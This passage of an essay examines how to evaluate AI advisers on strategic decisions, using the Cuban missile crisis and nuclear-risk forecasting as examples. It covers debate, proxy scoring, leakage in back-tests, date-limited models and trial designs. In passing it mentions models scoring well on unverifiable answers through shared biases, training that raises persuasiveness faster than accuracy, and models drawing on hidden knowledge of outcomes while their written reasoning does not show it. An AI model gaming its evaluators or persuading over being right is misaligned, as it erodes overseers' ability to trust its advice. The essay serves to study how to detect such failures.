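Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but earns more by answering "lynx", because others will not know the species. In October 1962, an adviser who had secretly learned that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba would have lost money by using the information if the other group lacked it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10%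 chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, but this reasoning does not work for a state secret. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey after the Covid-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. In an experiment with a related method, people who played repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while people on a fixed fee were more truthful. Language models might not need to coordinate to score well. The models in the trendslop study kept giving the same advice, so they would probably have earned excellent reciprocal scores.

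*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes extending the method to explanations by scoring people on how well they predict which explanations other forecasters will find insightful. This would reward attention to good arguments if the other forecasters recognise them, but otherwise it would reward attention to the same appealing qualities that mislead raters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have been better judges or simply thought more like the typical participant.

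### Letting advisers argue

In a structured debate, two advisers defend opposing options, each answers the other's case, and a judge picks the winner. Developers can train AI advisers by rewarding whichever wins. The judge doesn't have to find every flaw, because each adviser has a reason to point out the other's.

A debate in 1962 over whether to choose a blockade or a strike would have been of some use to a judge. The side favouring a blockade could have said that a strike would miss many of the missiles, and the judge could have asked for the intelligence behind that estimate. The side favouring a strike might have argued that Khrushchev would not dare to retaliate. The judge could have compared the arguments on that point but could not have looked up the answer. Even specialists with access to the declassified documents still disagree about the crisis.

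Experiments with debate have been discouraging. The months of debate in the 2022 tournament on existential risk barely changed anyone's views. In a later exercise, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions that would most change their views and could be answered by 2030. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Language models that deliberated with one another also gained little accuracy in the tests described earlier.

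These studies measured whether the debaters or forecasters changed their own answers. A neutral judge might learn more from a debate than the participants do, so the studies do not rule out debate as a way to grade advice. However, rewarding the winner may also improve an adviser's persuasiveness faster than its accuracy. Ought lists persuading people in short conversations among the tasks that AI can learn easily, because the results come quickly.

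### Waiting for a better-informed judge

Some claims in strategic advice are hard to grade only because they are new. A memo recommending sanctions might predict that the target's currency will fall by a fifth and that two allies will join. An evaluator can check both predictions after six months, and developers can use the results as training data. This has some value because many strategic memos contain such predictions and few people return to score them. But these short-term results do not show what would have happened without sanctions, or whether the policy will look wise in ten years.

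A more ambitious proposal appears in the discussion of *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay arguing that AI systems could soon do high-level strategic analysis. An AI system would recommend a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator available would grade it on a numerical scale. Until then, forecasting systems would predict that grade, giving developers a provisional score to use now.

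The later evaluator could choose a few recommendations at random and investigate their factual claims thoroughly. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. Delayed payment works badly for catastrophes, though. An employee who will be paid only if the firm survives has an incentive to report no risk of bankruptcy, and an adviser on nuclear war has a similar incentive to understate the risk.

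The forecasting systems would also be predicting the evaluator's mistakes, because they are predicting its grades. If the evaluator of 2036 was trained on the same business writing as today's models, it may still give fashionable advice high marks. It will also have access to the outcome, which can bias its view of the original decision. Hiding the outcome would reduce that bias but also remove some of the evidence that makes a later judge better informed. Organisers could ask for separate grades for the reasoning, given what was known at the time, and for the accuracy of the claims.

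An advantage of deferred grading is that more time can reveal facts about an option nobody tried. Six months after the missile crisis, a judge would not have known about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, but a judge in 1993 could have marked down an invasion memo for overlooking them, because the weapons were there whether or not Kennedy invaded. But Khrushchev never had to respond to an air strike. A better judge in 2036 may reason more carefully about what he would have done, but will have no observation to check the answer against.

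## Designing a test of transfer

Evaluators can measure how far skill on quick tasks carries towards strategic decisions, even though high marks for reasoning or short-range forecasts do not show how an adviser will do on those decisions. For an AI adviser, the cleanest comparison uses two copies of one model. The developers train one copy on short-range questions and give the control copy the same amount of unrelated practice. If the trained copy then does better on harder tasks, the training has transferred. A comparison with another company's model would mix the effect of the training with every other difference between the two models.

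### What to settle before the results come in

The evaluators should file the forecasts, the scoring method and the planned analysis with an outside body before any result is known. This did not happen with the sample bets on Tetlock's 25-year study.

Developers also need to keep whole types of task out of the training, because new election questions are a poor test of transfer for a model trained on elections. They might train a model on elections, prices and sport, then test it on treaties, sanctions and troop movements. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a good benchmark score may not mean good forecasting in practice, partly because developers can tune a system to the benchmark.

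The trained copy should have to beat both the control copy and a simple rule, such as always predicting the base rate. In Freeciv, one model could easily have beaten another while both lost to the base rate. The evaluators should also say which result would count against transfer. Otherwise a supporter can always blame a failure on the test being too hard.

### A ladder of horizons and stakes

In one design, evaluators ask the same question with progressively later deadlines. They might choose several hundred pairs of rival countries and ask whether each pair will have a deadly clash within one month, one year and three years. Both copies answer on the same day with the same information. Because only the deadline changes, a fall in skill cannot come from a change of subject.

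Raw Brier scores are misleading for comparing one-month and three-year forecasts because clashes are rarer in a month than in three years. Evaluators can instead measure skill as the percentage by which the adviser's score is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Suppose the base rate scores 0.05 at one month and 0.20 at three years, while the adviser scores 0.04 and 0.18. The adviser's lead doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, but skill halves from 20% to 10%.

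Extending the resulting curve to horizons nobody has tested is unreliable, because curves that nearly match at short horizons can differ widely at long ones. Suppose skill is 30% at one month, 24% at four months and about 18% at sixteen. If skill falls by six points with every fourfold increase in the horizon, it will be 6% at 21 years. If it instead falls by a fifth each time, it should be 19% at sixteen months and will be 12% at 21 years. A test would need an enormous number of questions to tell 18% from 19%. Neither curve allows for a sudden reversal like the one Merrill and colleagues found in measles forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* includes a chart of accuracy declining towards 2040, but the chart is a projection.

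Evaluators can vary the stakes separately from the time horizon by asking, at each horizon, about a city budget, a national reform and a military confrontation. They can also bring the test a little closer to advice by scoring the adviser's explanations. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring an explanation by how much it improves other people's forecasts. If an official reads the adviser's reasoning and moves from 40% to 25% on an event that does not happen, the official's Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.0625, and the adviser gets credit for the difference. This rewards explanations that improve forecasts over those that merely please, though the explanations still concern what will happen rather than what to do.

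### Trials on decisions that recur

Cities, firms and aid agencies make middle-sized decisions by the hundred, which allows a randomised trial. An aid agency might have to choose, in each of many districts, between spending a grant on textbooks and spending it on teacher training. The trial would run as follows:

1. The agency defines success, such as a set rise in test scores after a year.
2. Both copies recommend an option for every district.
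3. Where they disagree and the agency finds either option acceptable, a coin toss decides whose recommendation it follows.
4. The evaluators compare the two success rates.

The districts that went the other way show, on average, how the rejected advice would have turned out.

If following the trained copy raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the test needs about 384 districts in each group by the usual standards, or 768 in all. If the copies disagree a quarter of the time, the agency has to consider about 3,100 districts to find 768 where they disagree. Tossing the coin for every district, including those where the copies agree, would shrink the difference from 10 points to 2.5, and the test would then need about 12,500 districts.

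Officials will not always follow the coin flip. If they follow only half the recommendations and otherwise do what they would have done anyway, the difference shrinks to five points and each group needs about 1,560 districts. The evaluators must still include in the analysis the cases where officials ignored the advice, because officials may ignore it when it is bad.

A trial like this tests choices, which no forecasting score does. But a school district has no opponent who studies the plan and tries to defeat it. Firms do have competitors, but if an advised shop takes its extra customers from a shop in the comparison group, the trial will overstate the benefit of the advice. If results take many years, the trial would also have to use earlier outcomes as substitutes, which relies on the assumptions behind Athey and colleagues' surrogate index.

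### Early warnings of a distant outcome

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests asking short-range questions about early warnings of a long-range outcome. Each warning should be closely related to the outcome but only weakly related to the others.

Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war between two great powers within 20 years at 10%. The early question is whether their navies will have a deadly clash in the next three years. The adviser thinks a clash has a 30% chance if the war is going to happen and a 10% chance if it is not. The overall chance of a clash is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. If one occurs, the chance of war becomes

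(0.1 × 0.3) / 0.12 = 25%

If none occurs, the estimate falls to (0.1 × 0.7) / 0.88, or about 8%. So there is an 88% chance that three years of waiting will lower it by only about two points.

The result also tests only the 12% forecast. A second adviser might also put the chance of a clash at 12% but think that clashes have nothing to do with war. The two advisers would get the same Brier score, but after a clash the first would put the chance of war at 25% and the second would still put it at 10%. Early-warning questions can therefore test whether an adviser can predict the warning signs, but not whether the adviser is right about what they mean.

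Several warnings together can move an estimate much further than one. Three independent warnings, each three times as likely if war is coming as if it is not, would raise an estimated 10% chance of war to 75%. If all three were symptoms of a single quarrel and always appeared together, they would count as one warning and raise the estimate only to 25%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes an *Evidence Ratio* for choosing among possible warnings. A panel of superforecasters estimates the chance of the distant outcome under each answer to an early question. The ratio is the gap between the panel's two average estimates, divided by the average of their standard deviations (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the averages are 25% and 8% and the standard deviations are 10 and 5 points, the ratio is about 17/7.5, or 2.3. The ratio would be close to zero for a question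 about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, because the answer would barely change the panel's estimates.

The ratio doesn't account for how likely the warning event is to occur. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of nuclear extinction, but the report puts its chance at perhaps less than 0.001%, compared with 1% to 10% for small naval skirmishes in the South China Sea. A high ratio shows only that forecasters agree on what a warning means, and they may all be wrong. The report proposes a randomised trial of whether policymakers change their views faster when they see high-ratio questions. That would measure persuasion, since policymakers can quickly adopt a worse view.

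### Near misses

Near misses are early warnings we already have, but people interpret them in opposite ways. Hellman treats the Cuban missile crisis as an event that almost ended in disaster by chance. An optimist could reply that the safeguards held in that crisis and in every incident since.

Counting the incidents does not lower the upper limit on the yearly risk of nuclear war. None of the 60 on Baum and colleagues' list led to nuclear war, so by the rule of three the risk per incident could be as high as 5%. At 60 incidents in 81 years, the yearly risk could be as high as 3.7%, the same limit we get from counting years without nuclear war. Analysts disagree about how close each incident came to war, and the incidents add information only if they can agree on this.

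A test could at least check the people who make such judgments. The evaluators would write accounts of many military incidents, end each one at its most dangerous moment, and disguise the names and dates. Some incidents would have led to shooting or war, and others would have ended without either. If the incidents that an adviser gives a 30% chance of escalating do escalate about 30% of the time, the adviser's view of a near miss deserves some weight. But this would validate only judgments about steps that have happened often, such as from a stand-off to shooting. No incident has gone from a nuclear alert to a nuclear exchange, so nobody can check an estimate of that step in the same way.

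### Back-tests and leaked outcomes

Evaluators can back-test an adviser on past crises without waiting, because the outcomes are already known. They give the adviser only the information available just before a crisis, ask for forecasts and compare these with what happened. However, an AI model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem called *leakage*.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, although 98.8% of their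 written reasoning did not refer to later events.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text reached roughly that far, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training text to cover, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

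Web searches can also return information from after the cutoff, even with a date limit. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, the filter returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. On 93 questions, giving a model the leakiest pages improved its Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108 (lower is better). El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead.

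### Models that stop at a date

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the event. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When the models' training text predated the result, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.33 points, so hindsight inflated the apparent skill by about a sixth.

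Back-tests inflate scores by widely varying amounts when a model has already read about the period being tested. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) forecast which words executives would use when presenting their companies' results. Back-tests on years covered by the models' training text inflated the score of a modern language model 5.5 times as much as that of a model built on text from 1976 to 1995. On later presentations, the model built on old text did as well as modern ones. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) found that later training data generally made financial forecasts less accurate. Evaluators therefore cannot correct a leaky back-test by subtracting a fixed amount.

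Date-limited models are also weaker than the advisers a government would want to use. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, which narrowed but did not close the gap with unrestricted models of similar size. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of their date-limited models as a conservative lower bound.

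Models for older crises have even less text to learn from. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its best version gave the right year and correct details only 6.2% of the time when asked about major events from before its cutoff. A larger model, talkie, with a cutoff at the end of 1930, scored 34.5% on the same test.

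Both models contain information from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM's training data included material on the 1964 Civil Rights Act because library records date some periodicals by their first volume. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows talkie naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing his laws. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie also contains some details of the Second World War, yet it describes such a war as unlikely.

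A back-test on a model this weak can test the training method, but it cannot certify a strong model. Developers could train one copy of talkie on short-range questions from the newspapers of 1931 to 1935, then compare it with a control copy on crises after 1935. They could test horizons of 20 or 50 years without waiting for the outcomes. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. So far they have found that talkie assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s. This measure is only a start, because unfamiliar vocabulary can also lower the probability.

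The evaluators would have to use every crisis on a standard list, because using only famous ones would favour an adviser who always predicts trouble. They still would not learn how the rejected options would have turned out.

Researchers could also wait for a crisis that begins after a current model's training has ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes such a study of the fighting in the Middle East in February and March 2026, though the study aimed to examine the models' reasoning, not to score their forecasts. A live crisis lets researchers test the strongest models, but it provides only one set of closely related outcomes, and later models will have been trained on accounts of it.

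### Finding good forecasters sooner

All these tests would go faster if evaluators could discard weak advisers early. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, and that the Good Judgment Project needed nine months. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023; published in Management Science in 2025) proposes a scoring method to shorten the search.

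Related methods score a forecast against other people's forecasts before the event resolves. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* reports that these scores were competitive with ordinary ones in a large geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* identified talented forecasters in an experiment by their similarity to their peers, without using resolved events.

Scoring against a crowd forecast instead of the outcome takes fewer questions because it removes the luck in the outcome. In the sample-size formula, *q*(1 − *q*) represents that luck, and it equals 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance. If the crowd forecast misses the true probability by about ten points in either direction, 0.1² = 0.01 replaces that term, and the number of questions needed to detect a ten-point error falls from 659 to about 31.

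Scoring advisers against the crowd works only if the crowd's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. If the crowd errs in the same direction as a bad adviser, and its error is more than half as large, the bad adviser will score better than a perfect one, however many questions there are. Proxy scores are therefore useful for screening out weak advisers, but not for showing that an AI system has become better than the crowd.

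### One programme for an AI adviser

A government could combine these designs in a single programme. It would first use proxy scores to eliminate weak candidates, then put the surviving model's trained and control copies through the parts in the table. The questions would have base rates near 30% at every horizon, so that gaps in Brier score are comparable across horizons.

| Part | Independent cases | Smallest difference it would probably detect | Wait for results |
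|---|---|---|---|
| One-month forecasts | 2,000 | 0.003 in Brier score | 1 month |
| One-year forecasts | 1,320 | 0.005 in Brier score | 1 year |
| Three-year forecasts | 1,320 | 0.005 in Brier score | 3 years |
| Disputed middle-sized decisions | 768 | 60% success against 50% | 1 to 2 years |
| Back-test on past crises | At most 165 | An error of 20 points | None, once the models exist |

If the questions came in related groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it would take about 4,100 three-year questions to equal 1,320 independent ones. The back-test is so small that it could catch only a serious failure. Early warnings and near misses would add evidence about particular risks, but they depend too much on disputed judgments to determine whether the result is a pass.

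Suppose the developers expect the training to improve one-month Brier scores by 0.010. The evaluators could register this rule:

- The trained copy passes a horizon if the whole 95% range for its advantage lies above zero and it also beats the base rate.
- A range that lies wholly below 0.005, half the expected advantage, counts against transfer to that horizon.
- Any other result leaves the question open, and the evaluators collect more cases.
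- The evaluators take the horizons in order and stop at the first one that the copy does not pass, so that repeated testing does not produce a pass by luck.

The results might look like this.

| Horizon | Trained copy's advantage | 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.014 | Pass |
| One year | 0.007 | 0.003 to 0.011 | Pass |
| Three years | 0.000 | −0.004 to 0.004 | Counts against transfer |

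The trial would have its own rule, with a threshold of ten percentage points. If decisions that followed the trained copy's advice succeeded nine points more often, with a range of 2 to 16, the copy would pass. The government could then rely on the training for decisions like those in the trial and for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for three-year forecasts.

The developers will have replaced the model before the three-year results arrive, so the programme tests a training method more than a particular product. For each new model, testers would have to repeat the quick parts and start the slow ones again.

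### The step that rests on assumption

A model that passed every test would still not have faced a decision like Kennedy's. The highest rungs cover forecasts three years ahead and choices about issues such as school grants. A nuclear crisis adds an opponent who reacts, secret information and the risk of a failure too harmful for any trial to allow. Simulators such as ForecastBench-Sim can add opponents, but only ones that follow a program. A government that used the model in a crisis would be assuming that the model's advantage holds under all these changes together, and more cases on the lower rungs would not test that assumption.

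The government can still work out how confident it needs to be. Suppose the trained copy's advice raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 points if the assumption holds and lowers it by 5 points if it does not. With probability *a* that the assumption holds, following the advice is worthwhile when

10a > 5(1 − a)

or when *a* is above one-third. If mistaken advice would instead lower the chance of a good outcome by 40 points, *a* must be above 80%. Passing the tests is a reason to raise *a*, but nobody can calculate by how much without a record of how advisers who passed such tests later did in real crises.
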